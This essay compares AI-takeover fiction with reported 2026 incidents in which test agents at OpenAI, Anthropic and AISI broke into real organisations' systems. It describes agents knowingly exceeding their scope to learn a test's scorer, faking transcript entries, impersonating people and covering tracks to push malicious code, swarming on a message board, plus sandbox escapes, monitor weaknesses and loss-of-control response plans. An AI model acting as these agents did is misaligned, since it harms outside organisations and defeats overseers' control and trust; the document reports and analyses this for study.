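In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from its developer and destroys humanity. They don't expect events to follow this path. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can't predict the moves but can predict that you will lose. *AI 2027* uses a similar comparison to warn that its own account becomes less reliable once the AIs are cleverer than the people writing about them. Both points are fair, but the prediction of defeat depends on the AI being an opponent, which a story can only assume.

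All these plots need a misaligned AI, but a set of stories on LessWrong, which their author calls "technical fiction", tries to do without one. In the stories, people think with the help of AIs connected to their brains. The AIs are helpful, harmless and honest, the companies follow the regulations, and the users consent. In 2050, when 70 per cent of the world's population has the technology, researchers discover that after eight years of use a brain can no longer manage without it. The courts then recognise the AIs as people, which means that users are thinking with another person's mind. In one story, Dr Sarah Chen's AI is breaking down, and moving her to a new one will destroy about 80 per cent of her memories of her own life. The AI offers to alter her brain chemistry, with her permission, so that she will be content with her reduced abilities.

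The author gives such a future a chance of 0.1 per cent at most, and argues that every component can meet its safety standard while the whole is abhorrent. The stories support a slightly weaker claim, because their standards were incomplete. Nobody had tested whether people could still stop using a product after many years. That omission is easy to make when each company tests its own product and nobody has the job of asking what happens once everyone depends on it. OpenBrain's definition of deployment has a similar gap, so the company can honour its agreement with the British while telling them nothing.

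### How AI 2027 has done so far

In February 2026, the authors compared their forecasts for 2025 with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable forecast a pace, where 100 per cent means that reality kept up with the scenario. Overall, they put the pace at about 65 per cent. Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | What happened |
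|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over the others | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The authors instead gave each category equal weight, a reasonable choice that makes their predictions look less accurate.

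Another result depends on which of the authors' curves one uses. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the longest coding tasks that AI systems can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take people. This length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

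In the scenario, the run from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. By August 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the prediction, according to their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

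The hardest number to grade is how much AI speeds up AI research, which most of the later plot relies on. The evidence in February was mixed. A randomised trial by METR found that software developers took longer with early-2025 tools, while the median respondent in a survey of Anthropic's technical staff reported coding twice as fast. The grade compares one educated guess with another, and one of the scenario's writers explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the low grade came mostly from a change in their own estimate of how much AI had been helping to begin with.

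The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called AI 2027 a work of fiction and complained that people had built their world around a fantasy. Its authors say that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely and that their median estimates were somewhat later. These statements are consistent because one year can be likelier than any other while most of the probability falls after it. Still, readers are likely to remember a year that appears in the title.

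Another sceptic responded with dated forecasts, as the authors had hoped. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) includes forecasts that, by the end of 2027, nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The first forecast already looks doubtful, since agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company in July 2026.

None of this tells us whether a committee like OpenBrain's would exist or how it would vote. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* rates most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 as on pace, but says that some were easy because they described things that were already true. The vote isn't due until October 2027, and at most one of the endings can happen, so nobody will be able to compare the two. The plot about misalignment has a similar problem. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading* commented that nobody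 can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

However, one of the predictions graded as wrong, that a single company would be clearly ahead, does affect the scenario's politics. OpenBrain's committee can slow down the most advanced American research because it oversees that company. If three companies were equally advanced, a committee at one of them could vote 10–0 to stop and the other two would continue. The merger in the slowdown ending would then have to happen before the vote, when the president would have much less reason to attempt it.

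### Ten steps at 90 per cent

Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true, because the probabilities of the steps multiply, as they do for the assumptions behind the ticking bomb. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, a ten-step story has about a 35 per cent chance of happening in full, and a twenty-step story about 12 per cent.

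People often judge a scenario to be more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations that year. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story feel more believable.

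But the multiplication can also mislead people who want to dismiss a scenario, because the 35 per cent is only the chance of that exact story. The same ending might come about in other ways, including loss of control, in which an AI operates outside anyone's control and people can't regain control or can do so only at very great cost. If ten incompatible stories each had a 4 per cent chance and all ended that way, the ending would have a 40 per cent chance, even though each story was probably wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of reasoning. It works only if the other routes exist and aren't negligible, which the story of Sable can't show by itself.

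In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says that working through the details is valuable because it produces specific hypotheses, even if any particular one is unlikely. He and his co-authors also found that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed.

The details also let readers spot problems that a vaguer story would hide. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 because it can't trust it. In a footnote, the team then enlists Agent-4 to help train its replacement, since people can't keep up with the research unaided. The order of events may be a mistake, but a real company could be tempted to rely on a model it distrusts for the same reason.

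Lifland's defence works best for lessons that would still hold if the plot changed. If China had never stolen Agent-2, it would still be a mistake to define deployment so that outside testers never see the most powerful systems. If Agent-4 had a completely different design, the shutdown system would still be useless until somebody decided what counts as suspicious. The case for continuing to use Agent-4 depends much more on the plot, because it relies heavily on DeepCent being only two months behind. If DeepCent were two years behind, the case would be very weak.

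The defence works less well for the dates and the endings, especially since the authors call the scenario their best guess. Officials have read it too, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios. An official would be relying on only one or two steps of the story to conclude that AI companies need a clear rule for emergency shutdowns, but on nearly all of them to conclude that the president must merge the American companies in November 2027.

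## Real containment failures of 2026 compared with the stories

Between 20 and 28 July 2026, three organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had targeted real people or companies. Two were the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the third was the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests developers' models. *AI 2027* had set its crisis more than a year later, in October 2027. All three organisations have since published accounts, so readers can check some premises of the containment stories against how real AI agents and the people in charge of them behaved.

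The incidents all began with cybersecurity tests, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, often called a flag. Testers switch off some of the safeguards that released models have to find out the most a model can do.

### Seven hundred agents and a test score

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was meant to work alone in its sandbox and break into a program by using one particular flaw. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks couldn't be done this way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written.

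On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the impossible tasks left a request for help on an internal service that other agents could reach. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages there. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical account. Nearly all the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate and had never intended to release.

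The agents wanted to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym they believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained it. They therefore wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and hoped to find out from private data at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer, though the investigators had no time to check those labels carefully. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check and looked only at the flag, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier by submitting it.

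The agents also knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned that the attack was outside its scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and a different agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that objected appears to be the one that first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, so its scruples seem to have been inconsistent.

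No agent warned a human, and the investigators found only three to six transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered it. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so was less than 0.1 per cent (0.99⁷⁰⁰). Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1 per cent or their decisions weren't independent, and both are plausible. Some agents couldn't see any way to contact a person. Most were copies of one model reading the same board, so they provided much less protection than the same number of different guards would have.

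People at OpenAI had several chances to notice, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists as signs the company missed or failed to act on. The main dates, from OpenAI's own reports, are these:

- On 12 May, an agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May, an internal team sees an agent using such notes, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't be able to.
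- On 27 June, a security alert leads staff to an earlier message board. The people on call advise that nobody needs to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashes the service that carries their messages. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also wipes the board, and resumes testing on 7 July.
- From 10 to 13 July, agents break into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it.
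- On 19 July, an alert about an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems starts the investigation that links OpenAI to the attack the next day.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing whose agent it was. The attack was already fading by then. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running at once. The investigators think some outside process killed them. The shutdown is very unlikely to have been a response to the attack, since Hugging Face didn't announce the attack until 16 July and OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

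OpenAI already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running during these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has tuned the monitoring since learning what to look for. Even so, the company had put stronger protections around the models it sold than around a more reckless one it kept in-house.

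### Real companies in a pretend world

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions in all three incidents told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments.

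Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985) turns on the same mistake. Ender Wiggin, a boy at a military academy, wins what he thinks is a simulated battle and then learns that he has destroyed a real species. His commanders lied to him because they thought he wouldn't have fought so ruthlessly otherwise. Anthropic's staff believed what they told Claude, so nobody was in a position to correct it. But Ender has no reason to suspect the truth until it is too late, whereas all three models came across evidence of it and reacted differently:

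- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and in one or more of them it reached several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped for that reason.
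- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software where anyone could download it, and 15 real systems ran it. Beforehand it had reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". Then it talked itself out of the worry, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the scene.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later, it noticed that the machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

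Mythos 5's mistake is partly understandable. Designers fill these exercises with realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence of a real one. Suppose that one exercise in 1,000 is connected to the internet by accident, and that a suspicious sign appears in all of those and in a fifth of the rest. An agent that sees the sign should put the chance that its target is real at about 0.5 per cent. If breaking into a real company does 1,000 times as much harm as abandoning a test, the agent should stop whenever that chance is above about 0.1 per cent. It should therefore stop in this case, even though it is almost certainly in a simulation.

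An agent that followed this rule would also abandon a fifth of the sealed exercises, so its testers might underestimate how dangerous it is. Training models to get better at telling tests from reality may also help a deceptive one behave well only in tests, as SIGMA may be doing in *The Policy*. Anthropic's simpler suggestion is to tell the model exactly which systems it may attack, so that it wouldn't have to guess what is real.

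Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That fits the research model fairly well, but Opus 4.7 much less. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that researchers later edited a test transcript to make the possibility of real harm clearer, and the model kept attacking while acknowledging that possibility. This also counts against Anthropic's view, because a false belief can't be the whole explanation if a model that doubts the belief behaves the same way.

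The first review also missed a batch of records. Anthropic discovered them in August and found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system, SecurityWeek reports. The company eventually scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### An open door in Britain

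AISI gave its agents internet access to see what they could do with the resources a human attacker would have, so they didn't need to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people, and used these false identities to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being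 alert.

Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The runs weren't independent, so these percentages aren't reliable measures of how often each model misbehaves. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions trace back to a single agent's campaign.

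Impossible tasks may have played a part here too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge was impossible within its limits. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still went beyond those limits. The testers also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because they hadn't thought a model with safety training would need to be told.

### Who investigated

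Almost everything known about these events comes from the organisations responsible for them. They have been unusually open, and Hugging Face's own disclosure fits OpenAI's account, but each organisation chose what to look for and what to publish. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their inquiry, but OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate, or how training had produced the behaviour.

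Wijk and colleagues also had far more material than three people could read, so they handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have been covering for them. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have. In *The Policy*, SIGMA warns Eleanor about this same problem of judging a system with its own help. The investigators at least checked samples by hand and published their doubts.

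The incidents don't provide a rate that applies elsewhere, because the tests differed in difficulty, internet access and how closely anyone checked for incidents. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten in 122 to about one in 12. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, which is enough to rule out a single freak event. The count omits incidents that nobody noticed, and some surely exist, since two of the organisations Claude broke into didn't know until Anthropic told them.

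Nearly all of this happened in tests of hacking ability with safeguards switched off. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Ordinary users are therefore much less likely to encounter this behaviour. But some risk to outsiders remains, because developers have to test models before release, often without the usual safeguards.

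### Feature by feature

| Feature | The usual story | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's first three incidents | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Freedom, survival or power | Passing a test, mainly by learning how it was scored | Passing a test | Passing a test |
| Awareness | The machine knows exactly what it is doing | Agents knew the attack was out of bounds | Each model was told it was in a simulation, and had doubts | Unclear |
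| Number of systems | One | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | One at a time | Mostly one, whose leftovers others used |
| What failed in the institution | A guard gives way, or the builders have no way back in | Isolation, and the response to warnings | The network set-up, and checks on it | Internet access without live monitoring |
| Who noticed first | The guard or the builder | Hugging Face | Anthropic, up to three months later | A maintainer challenged the code; AISI's security staff spotted odd traffic |

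The most accurate prediction in the stories was that a system would pursue its assigned goal past the limits its makers had in mind. Felipe, the AI in Pat Cadigan's story, attacks a control station for reasons nobody had approved, but it thinks it is saving lives, whereas the real agents broke into a company for a test score. OpenAI attributes this partly to training. During a run that contributed to the research model, complicated forms of cheating became more common, and the training rewarded some of them.

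The stories also portrayed overconfident builders accurately. In *Colossus*, the makers seal the machine away because they can't imagine needing to interfere. OpenAI's staff made a more ordinary mistake when they saw agents passing notes and reaching the internet, treated the episode as a software fault, fixed it and started again. This is closer to *The Policy*, in which Eleanor makes a good rule and her team gradually stops following it. AISI admits to a similar mistake. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

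*AI 2027* was particularly accurate on two points. First, OpenBrain's agreement with the British in the story covers only models that leave the company, and OpenAI's strongest safeguards covered mainly the models it released. Second, the copies of Agent-4 coordinate through a shared memory, and OpenAI's agents, which didn't have one, made their own. They divided the work, kept mailboxes for one another and, after a case of mistaken identity, began signing messages cryptographically.

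Hardly anything in the record resembles hatred of human beings. The agents tampered with some of their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked entries, but the agents' reasoning for this concerned the automatic scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The AISI case is a partial exception, because the agent there deceived people and covered its tracks, but it wanted something from them and showed no sign of wishing them harm.

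The agents on the board also didn't act as one. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as permission and ran the code. A story about one villain can't show this kind of failure, in which no agent is fully in charge and each takes the others' participation as a reason to join.

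The fiction and the events differ most on self-preservation. Tiffany's only goal in "Matryoshka Faraday Box" is not to die, and Agent-4 plans for its own future. On OpenAI's message board, agents ran experiments that could end their own runs, because the results might help others. One agreed to go ahead if it accepted what agents on the board called "permadeath". Another had a very large budget left and wondered whether stopping early would waste its chance. The others told it to sacrifice itself, and it agreed. These agents mostly thought their own tasks were already lost, so they weren't giving up much. But a guard who assumed that a machine would protect itself would still have misread them.

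The stories' guards are usually watching, even when they make bad decisions. At OpenAI nobody was watching the agents' reasoning, and at Anthropic some intrusions went unnoticed from April to July. AISI's staff did better, ending every run within an hour of the alert, though their general security monitoring raised it only after data had left the building. The person who refused the malicious code wasn't a guard at all. The project's maintainer was reviewing a stranger's contribution, as maintainers do every day, and didn't like the look of it. (How the organisations responded once they knew is the subject of the next section.)

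### Genies, swarms and HAL

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls these events "genie behavior", after the spirit who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The comparison fits Anthropic's incidents, because the instructions told Claude to find the flag and set no limits on where to look, and it also fits AISI's. It fits OpenAI's agents less well, because their instructions said that they must use one particular flaw and would fail if they did anything else. A genie follows the wording of the wish, but these agents knowingly broke their instructions and spent days trying to make it look as if they had followed them. The comparison may lead people to conclude that more careful wording would solve the problem, but it probably wouldn't have at OpenAI.

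News reports also drew on familiar plots. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Investigators' findings a month later contradict this story of an innocent machine, because agents had repeatedly written that the attack was out of scope. A Hugging Face employee's remark in the same article, that the agent wasn't trying to break things, is better supported. At least one agent refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen access.

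Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warns that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't "swarm and escape" from tests. Both words fit OpenAI's agents, which called themselves a swarm, but not Anthropic's incidents, in which single agents went through a connection that people had left open. Stronger containment might have stopped OpenAI's agents, while Anthropic needed someone to check whether the connection was closed.

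*The Terminator* is the comparison most likely to mislead. Hugging Face had to deal with a serious break-in, but a reader with Skynet in mind will look for hostility and a struggle for survival. Finding neither, the reader may decide there is little to worry about.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a more useful comparison. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, the trouble starts with HAL's orders, which require it to hide the purpose of the mission from the people it works with. An institution has given a capable system demands that it can't easily reconcile, and nobody notices the conflict. OpenAI's agents similarly had a task they couldn't complete by the only permitted method, and their training had taught them not to give up. The resemblance ends when HAL learns of the crew's plan to disconnect it and kills most of them to protect itself and its mission.

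*Person of Interest* comes closer still on one point, because the Machine tries to keep its memories even though Finch erases them every night. OpenAI's agents had limited budgets and would stop when these ran out. Some left their findings on the board. The agent that started the board passed a dossier to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of others. When OpenAI wiped the earlier board, agents that had trained while it existed built another within about two days. Unlike the Machine, though, they were preserving their work rather than themselves. Finch also knew what he was erasing, whereas OpenAI cleared the board as a side effect of a repair, and the people leading the repair didn't know the board existed.

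## Real emergency responses of 2026 compared with the stories

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had attacked it, and four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. By then the attack had been over for a week, so nobody had to race to switch off a machine. OpenAI and Anthropic spent the next four months deciding which parts of their work to stop, for how long, and whom to tell about what their agents had already done.

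### Partial pauses

Neither company shut everything down. They stopped particular kinds of work, some for days and some for weeks:

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
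| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

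OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026). The pauses affected reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Anthropic announced its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a model is about the gentlest emergency intervention. It costs the company sales, but no hospital or power station depends on a model that hasn't been sold yet, and the company can reverse the decision. Fiction writers seldom use it, probably because a shelved model can do little to move a plot forward.

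The September pause was the broadest. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its sandboxes. The agents got out, moved between systems and reached the live internet, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

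OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models for these tests. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain similarly enlists Agent-4, which it no longer trusts, to help train a replacement. A model that was hiding its abilities could have concealed the best way to escape, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little to hide from people.

According to the statement in The Tribune, OpenAI found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would catch. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected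 its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had restarted, three weeks after it did. News of the pause itself had come out within days.

### Slowing down without an incident

On 30 November, the leaders of both companies published essays about limiting the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revealed that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

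In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes laws to slow development instead. One would make companies wait before using a new model to help build better ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule as an experiment.

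The mathematician Olle Häggström was nearly speechless at how short a 14-day wait is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models follow once AI starts improving itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total. The legal wait that Amodei proposes, 60 to 90 days per generation, would add 12 to 18 months.

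Outsiders also have no way to check the longer delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also notes that Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in its October share-sale prospectus. This makes the November announcement look less like news, but it makes the delay easier to believe, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

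Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is little evidence of whether investors thought the six weeks a great sacrifice.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks Amodei is wrong about pausing. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that America should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume development, but only as fast as it had to.

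Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. If a year or two were enough, one country might be able to do it in the time its lead over the others gives it. Lifland thinks it will take many years, and no American company or government has a lead that long. Amodei never gives a figure, but he believes the right choices could make the risks very small, and Lifland thinks Amodei sees this as possible without much help from other countries.

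In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether their competitors follow comparable standards. They give the September pause as an example, and say it came "at a real competitive cost". Eleanor's team in *The Policy* has the same difficulty, and uses guesses about rivals it never contacts to justify carrying on. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how capable AI may become before its makers have shown that their safeguards are good enough. As a first step, OpenAI has started publishing a measure of how well its models predict text, which it treats as a rough indicator of their intelligence. Other companies could use this to judge how far ahead OpenAI is, but it doesn't measure whether a model stays within its task, which was the problem with GPT-6.1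 Astra.

### The Medicare notification

A pause may prevent the next incident, but it does nothing for people whose systems an agent has already entered. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

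- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past runs.
- At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- At 2:12 p.m. the next day, the agency's cybersecurity staff find the email during a daily sweep of that inbox.
- On 15 September, after a weekend and several rounds of checks, they confirm that the weakness is real.
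- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach.

The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't notice the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling anyone in Australia. The Australian government took the last nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

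Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately in future, and said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

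A reporting law would probably have shortened the 29 days. It would not have shortened the 54 if the reporting period began only when the company discovered the breach, and it could give companies a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed old records after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that had skipped this review would have had nothing to report. So a law should require companies to monitor for breaches as well as report them.

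The nine days are easier to excuse. An inbox that anyone can write to presumably attracts mistaken and malicious messages, so the agency's staff had good reason to check the claim before alarming the government. Colonel Grady has a similar problem in *Fail-Safe*, when he takes the president's order to turn back for an enemy trick. Both messages could be trusted, but the people receiving them had no quick way to know that. If OpenAI had had a named contact at the agency and used it in August, the staff could have started by examining the evidence instead of working out who was writing to them.

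By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### A plan for losing control

In every case so far, OpenAI and Anthropic could still stop their own agents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework published in May, plans for situations in which nobody can easily do so. It defines loss of control strictly, as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response will help, and the only useful work is prevention. Otherwise, the response has two steps.

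The first step, which Gruetzemacher calls containment, is mostly quarantine, because the system is already loose. Responders cut it off from what it depends on, such as datacentres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. The second step, threat neutralisation, means removing the system, or whatever made it dangerous, before anyone reconnects anything. If responders skip this step, the same problem returns. This happened to OpenAI on a small scale in July, when it unknowingly wiped its agents' message board and the agents soon built another.

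The right kind of quarantine depends on why control was lost. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. Circuit breakers act automatically and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when a reading leaves the safe range. He recommends a series of increasingly severe measures for an AI that is deliberately working against its operators. Higher authorities would approve each step and keep it in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

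He sorts the measures by how much they disrupt:

- Class 0 affects a single datacentre at most, and developers can usually handle it themselves.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by disconnecting networks or whole groups of datacentres.
- Class 2 shuts down power or production on a large scale. It could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control for good.

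The incidents of 2026 required only Class 0 measures and don't meet his strict definition of loss of control. In one of his examples of a Class 0 incident, an agent spreads malicious software from a datacentre until its developers notice and stop it. They then either end such tests or move them somewhere more secure. Two months later, roughly the same thing happened at OpenAI.

Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should move up a class when the damage from an incident exceeds roughly what the stronger measure would cause. That rule works badly if the damage is growing fast. Suppose a shutdown would cost $1 billion, and the damage doubles every day. If officials waited another week after the damage reached $1 billion, it would grow to $128 billion. A week before it reached $1 billion, it was less than $8 million, and a shutdown would already have been well worth the cost. But officials would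 have had to know then that the doubling would continue, and they could easily be wrong. The break-even probability handles this better, because it compares the cost of acting with the harm still to come.

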